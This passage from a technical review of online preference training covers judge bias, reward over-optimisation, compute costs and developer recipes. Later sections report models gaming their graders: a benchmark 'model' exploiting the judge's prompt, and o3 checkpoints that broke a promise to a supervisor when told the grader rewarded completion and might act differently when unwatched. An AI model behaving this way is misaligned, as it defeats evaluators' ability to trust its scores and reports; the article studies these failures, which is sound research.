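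An experiment in the paper's appendix helps separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the data. Zhang and colleagues repeated iterative DPO with an implicit preference model as the judge, and also ran an iterative version of DP3O. With the offline runs, this gives four combinations.

| | No explicit model | Explicit model with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 63.26% | 67.95% |
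| Fresh answers | 66.76% | 74.25% |

Fresh answers added 3.5 points without an explicit model and 6.3 points with one. The explicit model added 4.7 points with old answers and 7.5 with fresh ones. Together, the two added somewhat more than the sum of their separate effects. These results are for one small model on one dataset, and the paper does not report how much the results varied between runs.

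Another of their results is harder to explain if a judge's accuracy is what matters most. When a language model supplied the true preferences, an explicit preference model matched them 82% of the time and a prompted Gemma-2B judge only 52%, hardly better than chance. Yet training on their soft labels produced win rates against the reference model of 77% and 70% respectively, a much smaller gap.

### Is it only a stronger teacher?

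In all these controlled comparisons, the online judge cannot draw on better preference data than the offline policy does. Many of the best-known gains from AI feedback come from experiments without this control. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* argues that such gains are largely due to weak SFT data, as mentioned under OAIF.

In the usual pipeline, GPT-3.5 writes the SFT answers and GPT-4 judges the policy's later attempts. AI feedback improved the model substantially in this setup, but it brought little or no benefit when the judge also wrote the SFT answers. With Claude in both roles, AI feedback did not significantly beat SFT on Claude's answers alone.

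The objection applies to DNO and OAIF, where a much larger model judged the answers. It can't account for Tang and colleagues' results, since their proxy judge was no larger than the policy and was trained on the same pairs. Tajwar and colleagues see the objection as support for their own account, because SFT on the judge's answers makes the answers the judge prefers likely from the start, and fresh data matters least when those answers are already likely.

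### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. A separate preference model can extract more from the old pairs, and fresh answers let it correct the policy in cases the old pairs don't cover. Both effects should matter more when the policy has to move far from its starting point. A stronger judge can also add outside knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues call the separate judge model a key factor and argue that Tang and colleagues overlooked the judge's quality. But a separate judge is not enough to close the gap. In the shuffled-data experiment, the offline policy trained on the proxy judge's labels for the online run's answers and still fell short on three of the four datasets.

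Label noise may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues sampled their labels from the golden model's probabilities, so about 30% of the labels favored the worse answer even without added noise. An explicit preference model can average out such errors. Tang and colleagues apparently always labeled the golden model's preferred answer as the winner, which left much less noise to remove.

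Fresh answers also helped in the BPO experiments and in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, where the labeller stayed the same.

An experiment could separate the effects of sampling and labelling by combining three sources of answers with three labellers. The answers would come from the original dataset, from the SFT model in a single batch, or from the current policy throughout training. The labels would come from the golden model, an explicit preference model or an implicit one. Every run would use the same number of pairs and updates, and the comparison would be at equal KL divergence. If fresh answers stopped helping once the golden model did all the labelling, the labeller would be the main cause of their advantage, whereas if they helped just as much, the main cause would be the sampling.

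That design would not show whether fresh answers help by limiting drift or by providing new verdicts. Adding HyPO's unlabelled samples to DP3O would separate the two explanations. If the combination matched iterative DP3O, new verdicts would add little, and developers could skip the judge during policy training. If it performed worse, the new verdicts would matter.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation also implies that the advantage of online training should shrink when writing a correct answer is as easy as checking one. Yes-or-no questions would be a simple way to test this.

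## What happens when the judge is wrong

Fresh answers let the judge correct the policy's mistakes, but they also let the judge's own errors compound. If the judge overrates an answer, training makes that answer more probable, and the next batch contains more answers like it.

### How a small bias grows

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of three terms:

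$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's systematic bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The bias pushes in the same direction every time. Noise varies from one comparison to the next, so much of it averages out unless a preference model learns it as a rule, as in the label-noise tests.

Suppose a policy pads 10% of its answers, padding doesn't affect their quality, and the judge picks the padded answer in 55% of comparisons with a plain one. Padded answers then have a win rate five points higher than plain ones, whatever share of the policy's answers is padded. Each exact multiplicative-weights update with $\eta=10$ multiplies the odds of padding by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The share of padded answers rises to 15% after one round, 33% after three, 58% after five and 94% after ten.

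This growth requires a reference model that changes between rounds. Self-rewarding training, SPPO and DNO measure each round's change from the previous round's model, so the effects of successive rounds multiply. OAIF keeps the SFT model as its reference. With the IPO loss and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum in this example is 15% padding for both OAIF and offline IPO, however long training continues.

But a fixed reference gives less protection against errors that appear only in new kinds of answers. The wrong labels in an offline dataset are fixed, whereas an online policy keeps producing text that the judge has never seen, and training reinforces whatever the judge overrates. The invented thank-you messages in OAIF's early runs are an example, since few datasets would contain them.

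### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements, made with GPT-3 models. A "gold" reward model with six billion parameters labelled comparisons in place of people, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

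Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of $n$ answers. In these formulas $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ has nothing to do with the DPO setting. Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and is back at its initial level once $d$ is $e$ times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak.

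Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If the proxy's error is independent of quality and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy's score is real, so true quality rises more slowly but never falls. The decline therefore requires systematic errors or noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution produces.

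A KL penalty worked like early stopping in these experiments. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but gave no better gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. RSPO's results suggest that a penalty can do more than early stopping, since three rounds with penalties beat the best of nine SPPO rounds without them.

A policy trained offline can also over-optimise by extrapolating too far from the old preference pairs, even though it can't search for new errors in a judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and its relatives when GPT-4's verdicts are the measure of quality. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting the loss for length didn't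 prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Length, position and self-preference

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 recent science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. After the models revised their summaries so that nearly all were within 10% of a target length, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Longer summaries may have deserved some of their original wins, because they can include more facts. The study had no human verdicts for comparison.

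Other tests show much less length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. One possible reason is that the summaries were so alike that length was one of the few visible differences. Two samples from the same policy are often alike too, so the higher figure may be the better guide to what happens in training.

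Judges differ in their length bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers that the researchers had padded, a Claude model preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the researchers cut answers short, all the judges usually preferred the complete version. Developers therefore need to test the judge they plan to use. The usual remedies for a bias towards long answers are a length limit, an instruction to the judge to favour brevity, or a rule that picks the shortest of the high-scoring answers, as in Meta-Rewarding.

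Position bias was also large in the summary experiments. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders and forced the judge to choose one. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could reverse the bias.

Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal this position bias, because Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, including the biased ones.

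Position bias is probably less harmful in training than length bias, because a policy can learn to write longer answers but can't control where its answer appears in the judge's prompt. If the order is random, the bias acts as noise, but a fixed order is riskier. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* describes a 2026 re-implementation of DNO in which the teacher's answer was always the last candidate, so any bias toward the last position would have favoured the teacher throughout.

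The standard remedy is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and average the results, as OAIF does. But on a set of deliberately misleading answers, *Judging the Judges* found that swapping the order lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points. Zarei and colleagues let the judge declare a tie and made it assess each criterion before deciding, which together cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. S-SPPO, with a similar aim, weakens the targets for near-identical answers.

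Self-preference is harder to measure because a model may rank its own answer first when that answer really is the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight showed the bias, and giving them a scoring rubric didn't remove it.

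If a judge favors a policy's writing by a uniform amount, the bias cancels out when the judge compares the policy's answers only with one another. It matters when the judge compares them with another model's answers, as in DNO, or also evaluates the finished model. Ansari and colleagues also cite evidence that judges overrate text that is predictable to them. That bias doesn't cancel out, because some of a model's answers are more predictable than others. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families.

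### How far to trust the win rates

Answer length roughly indicates how much the judge's tastes may have influenced a result. The table compares several methods before and after three rounds of training, except for self-rewarding, which had two rounds on its own verdicts. Gains are in percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0. The DNO re-implementation used GPT-4o as both opponent and judge, so its gains aren't directly comparable with the others.

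| Method and model | Length, characters | Gain in plain win rate | Gain in LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 1,092 to 2,552 | 10.5 | – |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B | 1,676 to 2,163 | 16.3 | 11.4 |
| Iterative IPO, Mistral-7B | 1,676 to 2,760 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| DNO, Orca-2.5 | 1,174 to 2,228 | 18.0 | 11.8 |
| DNO re-implementation, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,237 to 3,786 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| DNO re-implementation, Mistral 7B | 1,375 to 7,506 | 13.1 | 11.7 |

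Every method made answers longer. Adjusting for length removes about a third of the gain for SPPO and the original DNO, and more than 60% for IPO. It removes only about a tenth for the re-implementation's Mistral model, although that model's answers grew the most. The way the adjustment works may explain this.

Dubois and colleagues model the chance that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ as

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\!\big(\Delta/s\big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

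The $\theta$ terms represent the two models' overall quality. $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its standard deviation across instructions, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, which can affect the two models differently through $\psi$. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the LC win rate. The regression estimates $\phi$ separately for each model from how its wins vary with length.

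The tanh function levels off at 1, so extra length matters less and less. If almost all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the length term is nearly the same for every instruction, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of the model's quality. A penalty on large values of $\phi$, meant to stop people from gaming the score with truncated answers, makes the regression attribute more of the combined effect to quality.

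Even in ordinary cases, the length adjustment is incomplete. Claude 2.1 had an LC win rate of 18.2% when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be concise and 30.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. That 12-point difference is about the size of the LC gains from SPPO and DNO. Some of it may reflect better answers, but it came from changing the prompt, without any training.

The LC win rate also corrects only for length, not for other features that judges favor, such as lists or a confident tone. Its rankings have a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's, which is strong evidence that it works for comparing many independently developed models, but weaker evidence that it works for models trained on the verdicts of a similar judge.

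*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such a connection can inflate results. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote 30,000 answers, and the researchers fine-tuned separate students on each set. All three teachers then judged the students. To calculate the leakage score for a pair of teachers, the researchers averaged the win rates that the two teachers gave a student, then found the percentage by which its own teacher's rate exceeded that average. If a student gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the rival, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%. The score is the mean excess for the two students.

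| Relation between the student's teacher and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

These figures come from Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Leakage isn't universal, since the score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. It also depends on how the student learns, and the score was 5.2% when the teachers only compared answers and the student trained on their verdicts with DPO. This result is encouraging for OAIF-style training, in which the judge doesn't write any answers. DNO is more exposed to leakage because GPT-4 also writes some of the winning answers.

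The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, although a small trained classifier identified the student 82% of the time. So the bias doesn't seem to require recognition. Rewriting answers to remove their style cut the score for one pair of teachers from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, telling the judge about the bias didn't help, but calibrating its scores on held-out examples reduced its biased errors by more than half.

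Benchmark judges can also fail completely. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "model" that answers every instruction with the same irrelevant reply, written to exploit how the judge processes its evaluation prompt. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 76.9%, which the length adjustment raised to an LC win rate of 86.5% because the reply was short. The best verified real model had 57.5%. The same "model" also scored extremely well on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Replies that contained only an appeal to the judge to choose them won less than 1% of the time. A high win rate is therefore not enough to prove that answers are good, and it is worth reading some of them, although none of this suggests that SPPO or DNO learned to cheat in this way.

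Human raters provide the best check, but few of the original papers used them for their main results. OAIF has the strongest human evidence, and the self-rewarding paper includes a small blind comparison. The main results for SPIN, SPPO, INPO and DNO come from automatic tests and AI judges, and those for Nash-MD and online IPO come from comparisons judged by PaLM 2.

Judges have improved a lot since then. On JudgeBench, where the better answer is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked it 67% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. Re-judging the old models' answers with a newer judge from another model family would be a cheap way to check some of the original claims.

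### Loss of diversity and other skills

A judge that slightly prefers one style can make a policy abandon equally good alternatives, as in the padding example. This can happen even when the judge is accurate. When Ye and Benton trained models directly on their stand-in expert's scores for too long, the models produced much the same output over and over, a failure called mode collapse.

Direct evidence from repeated preference training is limited. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) compared three ways of training repeatedly on GSM8K and tested the models on algebra problems from a different dataset. Solutions became less varied over the rounds. Repeated SFT and a mixture of SFT and DPO made models worse at the algebra problems, while repeated DPO made them better. All three methods widened the performance gap between easy and hard problems.

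*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models trained in the same three stages. One lost most of its diversity during SFT and the other during DPO, although DPO slightly increased diversity in a few mathematics and coding tasks. The range of meanings shrank while the wording stayed as varied. Measures based on word overlap, including the one that showed only a slight decline under SPPO, may therefore miss much of the loss.

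Progress in self-play for reasoning can reverse abruptly. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the average mathematics score of a Qwen3-4B model trained with an earlier method, R-Zero, fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. A version that penalised repetition in the training questions kept improving and reached 52.6. These models wrote their own questions, so the result applies less to most preference methods, which don't generate prompts.

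Skills that the judge doesn't test can also decline. Accuracy on GSM8K fell during self-rewarding training, DNO and the last round of SPPO on Mistral. This may be because general chat judges give little weight to correct arithmetic, but the experiments don't distinguish that explanation from ordinary forgetting.

### Refreshing and combining judges

Ye and Benton treat over-optimisation as a signal to stop and collect new feedback. In the version that rewrites the judge's instructions, the cycle is:

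1. Train the policy against the current judge for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert assess about 100 new answers.
3. Continue if the expert's scores have held up. If they have fallen by more than one standard deviation, stop.
4. Use the expert's written comments on recent answers to update the judge, then resume training.

Frequent checks matter because over-optimisation was difficult to reverse in the experiments. After the policy had learned to exploit the first judge, rewriting the judge's instructions generally didn't restore its original agreement with the expert. Fine-tuned judges held up better, so updating them at fixed intervals was enough. The checks are also expensive, and most of the expert assessments went into tracking quality and choosing between versions of the judge's prompt. Choosing the most uncertain or disputed answers for feedback was no better than choosing at random.

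*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also supports updating the judge. A scoring model updated throughout reinforcement learning stayed accurate, while a fixed one gradually got worse. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the policy's own answers are useful for updates. Under certain conditions, maximising a reward model's score produces the answers on which that model is wrong. An update still has to add better information, or it may only repeat the old errors, as happened when self-rewarding judges drifted.

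Averaging several judges' scores reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If ten judges all overrate long answers, their average will too. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier evidence that groups of reward models reduce exploitation but, for this reason, do not end it. Judges from different families should share fewer errors, though their training data may still be similar.

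Detailed rubrics make a judge's standards easier to inspect, but a policy can learn to satisfy each criterion without writing a better answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random criteria at every training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed list. In tests on medical and scientific questions with models of up to eight billion parameters, this raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on the other. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the rubrics before training begins, which could complement dropout. Most of these remedies come from reinforcement learning, and it is uncertain how well they would work with DPO-style losses.

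### Models that learn what the grader wants

A policy can exploit a judge's bias without representing the judge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the more troubling possibility that a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

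Each test used two copies of a model, fine-tuned on different sets of invented documents. One set might claim that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, while the other set reverses the claim. If each copy adopts the style that its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader's stated preference more strongly. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change, so a growing tendency to follow authority doesn't fully explain the trend. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

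The researchers also tested whether the model would break a promise to finish a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although using it would let the model finish. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

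This is only indirect evidence about online preference training. The o3 run used reinforcement learning at a much larger scale than the experiments with OAIF or SPPO, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding tasks they tested. Small models trained for a few hundred updates may not develop a useful concept of a grader. Still, online preference training also rewards a policy for predicting its judge's preferences, and the pressure to do so grows with longer runs and more capable models. Running the same test on early and late checkpoints from a long online DPO run would show whether the tendency appears there too.

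If it does, better judges will solve only part of the problem. A model that gives the answers it predicts the grader will score highly would also adapt to an updated judge, and its answers would improve during training, but the improvement might not last when the model predicts that its answers won't be graded.

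## What fresh data costs, and what developers use

Online training generates its own data, so each update takes more computation than an update of offline DPO, which only reads stored pairs. Developers can avoid much of this overhead by generating answers less often, or by generating them while training continues. Even so, several open recipes from 2024 to 2026 run DPO on ready-made pairs and use fresh answers only in a later reinforcement learning stage.

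### Counting answers and judgements

In an OAIF run of 2,000 updates with 128 prompts each, the policy writes two answers to every prompt, for a total of 256,000 pairs, or 512,000 answers. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so it also makes 512,000 judgements. SPPO generates five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, or 300,000 answers. Comparing each answer with itself and with every other answer to the same prompt, in both orders, would take 25 comparisons per prompt, or 1.5 million in total. Ten per prompt would be enough if the judge's verdicts didn't depend on the order.

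The amount of compute behind these counts depends heavily on the size of the judge. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. The table applies this rule to one preference pair, assuming an eight-billion-parameter policy that writes two answers of 250 tokens and a judge that reads 1,000 tokens in each of the two answer orders. The memory column allows two bytes per parameter for a model that only runs and 16 for the policy in training, which must also store gradients and the optimiser's running averages.

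| Job | Operations per pair, trillions | Memory, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing both answers | 8 | 16, plus a cache |
| Computing the reference model's probabilities | 8 | 16 |
| Training the policy | 24 | 128 |
| Judging, 0.4 billion parameters | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Judging, 8 billion parameters | 32 | 16 |
| Judging, 70 billion parameters | 280 | 140 |

Offline DPO needs only the operations in the second and third rows, which total 32 trillion. It can also compute the reference model's probabilities before training and then remove that model from memory. Online training can't do this because the answers are generated during training. Fresh answers and the smallest judge raise the total to about 42 trillion operations, while the largest judge raises it to 320 trillion.

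SPPO's small judge, PairRM, makes 1.5 million comparisons, while OAIF uses 512,000. At 1,000 tokens per comparison, PairRM would still need only about a sixtieth of the computation that a 70-billion-parameter judge would need for OAIF. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict needs more computation. A commercial judge uses no local memory, but its fees can be the largest expense, as they were in DNO's largest run.

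### Why writing answers is slow

By this count, writing the answers takes only a third as much arithmetic as training on them, but in practice it often takes longer. During training the whole text already exists, so the processor can work on all its tokens at once. During generation it has to finish each token before starting the next, and it reads all the model's weights from memory for every token. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the weights take up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs about 5 milliseconds per token and at least 1.2 seconds for an answer of 250 tokens, however fast it does the arithmetic.

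Generating many answers in parallel lets them share each read of the model's weights. But every unfinished answer needs its own cache of intermediate results. In Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token, so 256 answers of 1,000 tokens fill 34 gigabytes. Answers also differ in length. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one prompt in a batch can take much longer to answer than the others, which leaves processors idle until the last answer is ready.

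*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that vLLM, a library specialised for generation, produced text from a seven-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library. The two kinds of library handle a model differently, so developers often keep a separate copy for generation and send it the new weights after training updates. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) lists the models a reinforcement-learning step may need: the policy, an older copy of it, the reference model and sometimes a value model and a reward model.

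Generating fresh data can make training much slower. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found that online group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) took more than 12 times as long as GRPO on fixed data. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more probable. Iterative DPO adds much less time because it generates answers in bulk. In the DP3O experiments, three rounds took less than three times as long as offline DPO.

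### How often the answers need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how much of online training's benefit remains when the model generates responses less often. All their runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used 32 H200 GPUs for training. They used another eight GPUs to run the other models, or another 16 when a run combined mathematics with open-ended instructions.

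The mathematics training used 261,440 problems with known answers. A program checked each attempt, and DPO trained on a random correct attempt paired with a random incorrect one. A problem contributed nothing to that update if its attempts were all correct or all incorrect. The training on open-ended instructions used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An eight-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair.

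The table gives accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, the LC win rate as judged by an older GPT-4 model, and the Arena-Hard score as judged by GPT-4o. The update counts show how many times the copy of the model that writes the answers received new weights.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | LC win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
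| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

As on Math500, refreshing every 100 updates did as well on NuminaMath as refreshing every update. The AMC23 results add little because their standard errors are around five points. On instruction tasks, refreshing every ten updates nearly matched fully online training on AlpacaEval but scored seven points lower on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals are about two points either way. With the older GPT-4 as the Arena-Hard judge, the gap was less than two points. Among the methods with fresh answers, GRPO had the lowest LC win rate but the highest Arena-Hard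 score, so the results give no clear reason to prefer either GRPO or online DPO.

The training schedule may exaggerate the disadvantage of offline training on instructions. With 32 prompts per update, one pass through the 1,000 prompts takes about 32 updates, and the runs lasted up to 1,500. An offline run of that length repeats the same pairs nearly 50 times, while an online run gets new answers on every pass. A larger offline dataset might have narrowed the gap. Repetition may also explain why refreshing the answers every 100 updates was too unstable to use on this task, since the model would have trained on each batch about three times.

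Training on fresh answers sometimes diverged without warning. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this by raising a small constant in the optimiser that limits its steps when gradients are close to zero. In mathematics, answers could shrink to almost nothing if the reference model stayed fixed, so the researchers updated it together with the copy that wrote the answers. For instruction-following, they left the reference model fixed, and answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The model's choice of next token also became much less varied in the mathematics runs, and adding a term to the loss did not reliably prevent this.

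Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one gave about the same result as using one random pair, and GRPO did no better with 12 answers per prompt than with 8. Online DPO can therefore train on two answers per prompt, which takes less memory than training on a whole group.

### Generating and training at the same time

Lanchantin and colleagues point out that a model refreshed every $s$ updates can write all the answers for those updates in parallel, but they don't report the time saved. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured it for a related method, asynchronous training. Some processors write the next batch of answers while the rest train on the previous one. If generation takes time $g$ per step and training takes $t$, the time per step falls from

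$$g+t \quad\text{to}\quad \max(g,t)$$

Generating answers and training at the same time can cut the total time by at most half, when the two steps take equally long. The drawback is that the model always trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself.

In their largest test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with online DPO on eight H100 processors, one for generation and seven for training. The judge was a reward model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. The synchronous and asynchronous runs both won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, up from 31.8% before preference training, but the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter model trained asynchronously reached 52.6% accuracy in 129 minutes, compared with 52.2% in 218 minutes for the synchronous run. The paper describes this as "68% faster", which refers to speed. The asynchronous run took 41% less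 time, close to the saving in the larger test.

They also tested how stale the answers could be. The policy wrote enough answers for between 1 and 64 updates at a time and trained on them before writing more. PPO did best with entirely fresh answers but got worse quickly as they aged. Online DPO tolerated stale answers best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at 64 updates. Larger policies were less affected by staleness, but larger reward models made no difference. SFT on the better of two answers also suffered from staleness, so they suspect that DPO is robust because it contrasts the better answer with the worse one.

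Reinforcement learning often corrects for stale answers with importance sampling, the reweighting that Nguyen and colleagues applied to offline DPO. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the resulting instability to a few answers with very large weights. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted answers a batch is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

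If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the batch of 100 has an effective sample size of less than nine. One method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, which kept training stable with answers generated up to 128 updates earlier.

The speedup can be much larger for big models. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports that its asynchronous system ran more than ten times as fast as a synchronous baseline at 405 billion parameters. Overlapping generation and training can at most double the speed, so most of the gain must come from other changes, such as letting generation and training split the model across processors in different ways. LlamaRL's training runs with 8 and 70 billion parameters were sporadically unstable until the developers corrected for stale answers. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) replaces the loss with one designed for stale answers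 and reports gains in speed and performance over online DPO. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reuses earlier samples and matches or beats GRPO in mathematics and coding. Developers can avoid stale answers entirely by overlapping generation and training within a single iteration, as *Periodic Asynchrony* does.

### Fewer and cheaper verdicts

When training is slower than generation, developers can use the spare generation time to make better preference pairs. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the generating processor was idle half the time. They used that time to generate four answers per prompt instead of two, and trained on the best and worst. The reward gap between the paired answers roughly doubled, so half as many updates were enough, and the run reached almost the same win rate as synchronous training 2.5 times as fast. The model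 also moved further from its starting point.

Sampling more answers doesn't always improve results. In the re-implementation of DNO, one student answer per prompt worked as well as seven. Oh and colleagues found that choosing pairs carefully was slow and worked no better than choosing them at random.

The number of verdicts also depends on whether the judge compares answers or scores them. Comparing all pairs of eight answers takes 28 verdicts, or 56 in both orders, while scoring them takes eight. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes the trade-off. Scoring against a rubric takes fewer verdicts and puts all answers on a common scale, but it fails if the rubric is incomplete. Pairwise comparison measures relative quality directly but takes more verdicts and gives no absolute standard. The agents' developers used pairwise ranking. They also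 briefly tried rubric scoring, without tuning it, and saw no clear improvement.

### What developers report using

Most of the evidence about what developers use comes from developers of open models, who publish the most detail about their training. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite Llama 3.1 (2024) as an example of training in rounds, which is similar to the iterative DPO in the SPPO and DNO experiments.

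The Allen Institute for AI follows another pattern. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same three stages in training Tülu 3 and OLMo 3: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports DPO followed by the same kind of reinforcement learning for OLMo 2. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that their one-step asynchronous method was also used for Tülu 3.

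OLMo 3's DPO stage used 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the winner and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the loser, with no judge involved. GPT judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 were longer conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the idea behind the first kind delta learning. Training the policy to imitate the larger model's answers no longer improved it, but training it to prefer them to much worse answers still did. This fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the losers hardly matters. The results may differ because OLMo 3 had already learned what it could from good answers during SFT.

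Developers can train a model on published preference pairs that were built for a different one. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with DPO on OLMo 3's pairs. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and its developers suspected that the mechanisms for balancing the load among those parts were causing the problem. When they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning.

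Other developers put an AI judge inside reinforcement learning. K2, a 2025 model in the Kimi family from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, acts as its own critic on tasks that a program can't check, such as writing a research report, according to Kimi's website. Nain writes in *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, that the critic learned the basics of judging from preference data and ranks K2's answers by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. This is self-rewarding training, but K2 also trains on tasks with checkable answers, which gives it a source of correction that Yuan and colleagues' loop lacked.

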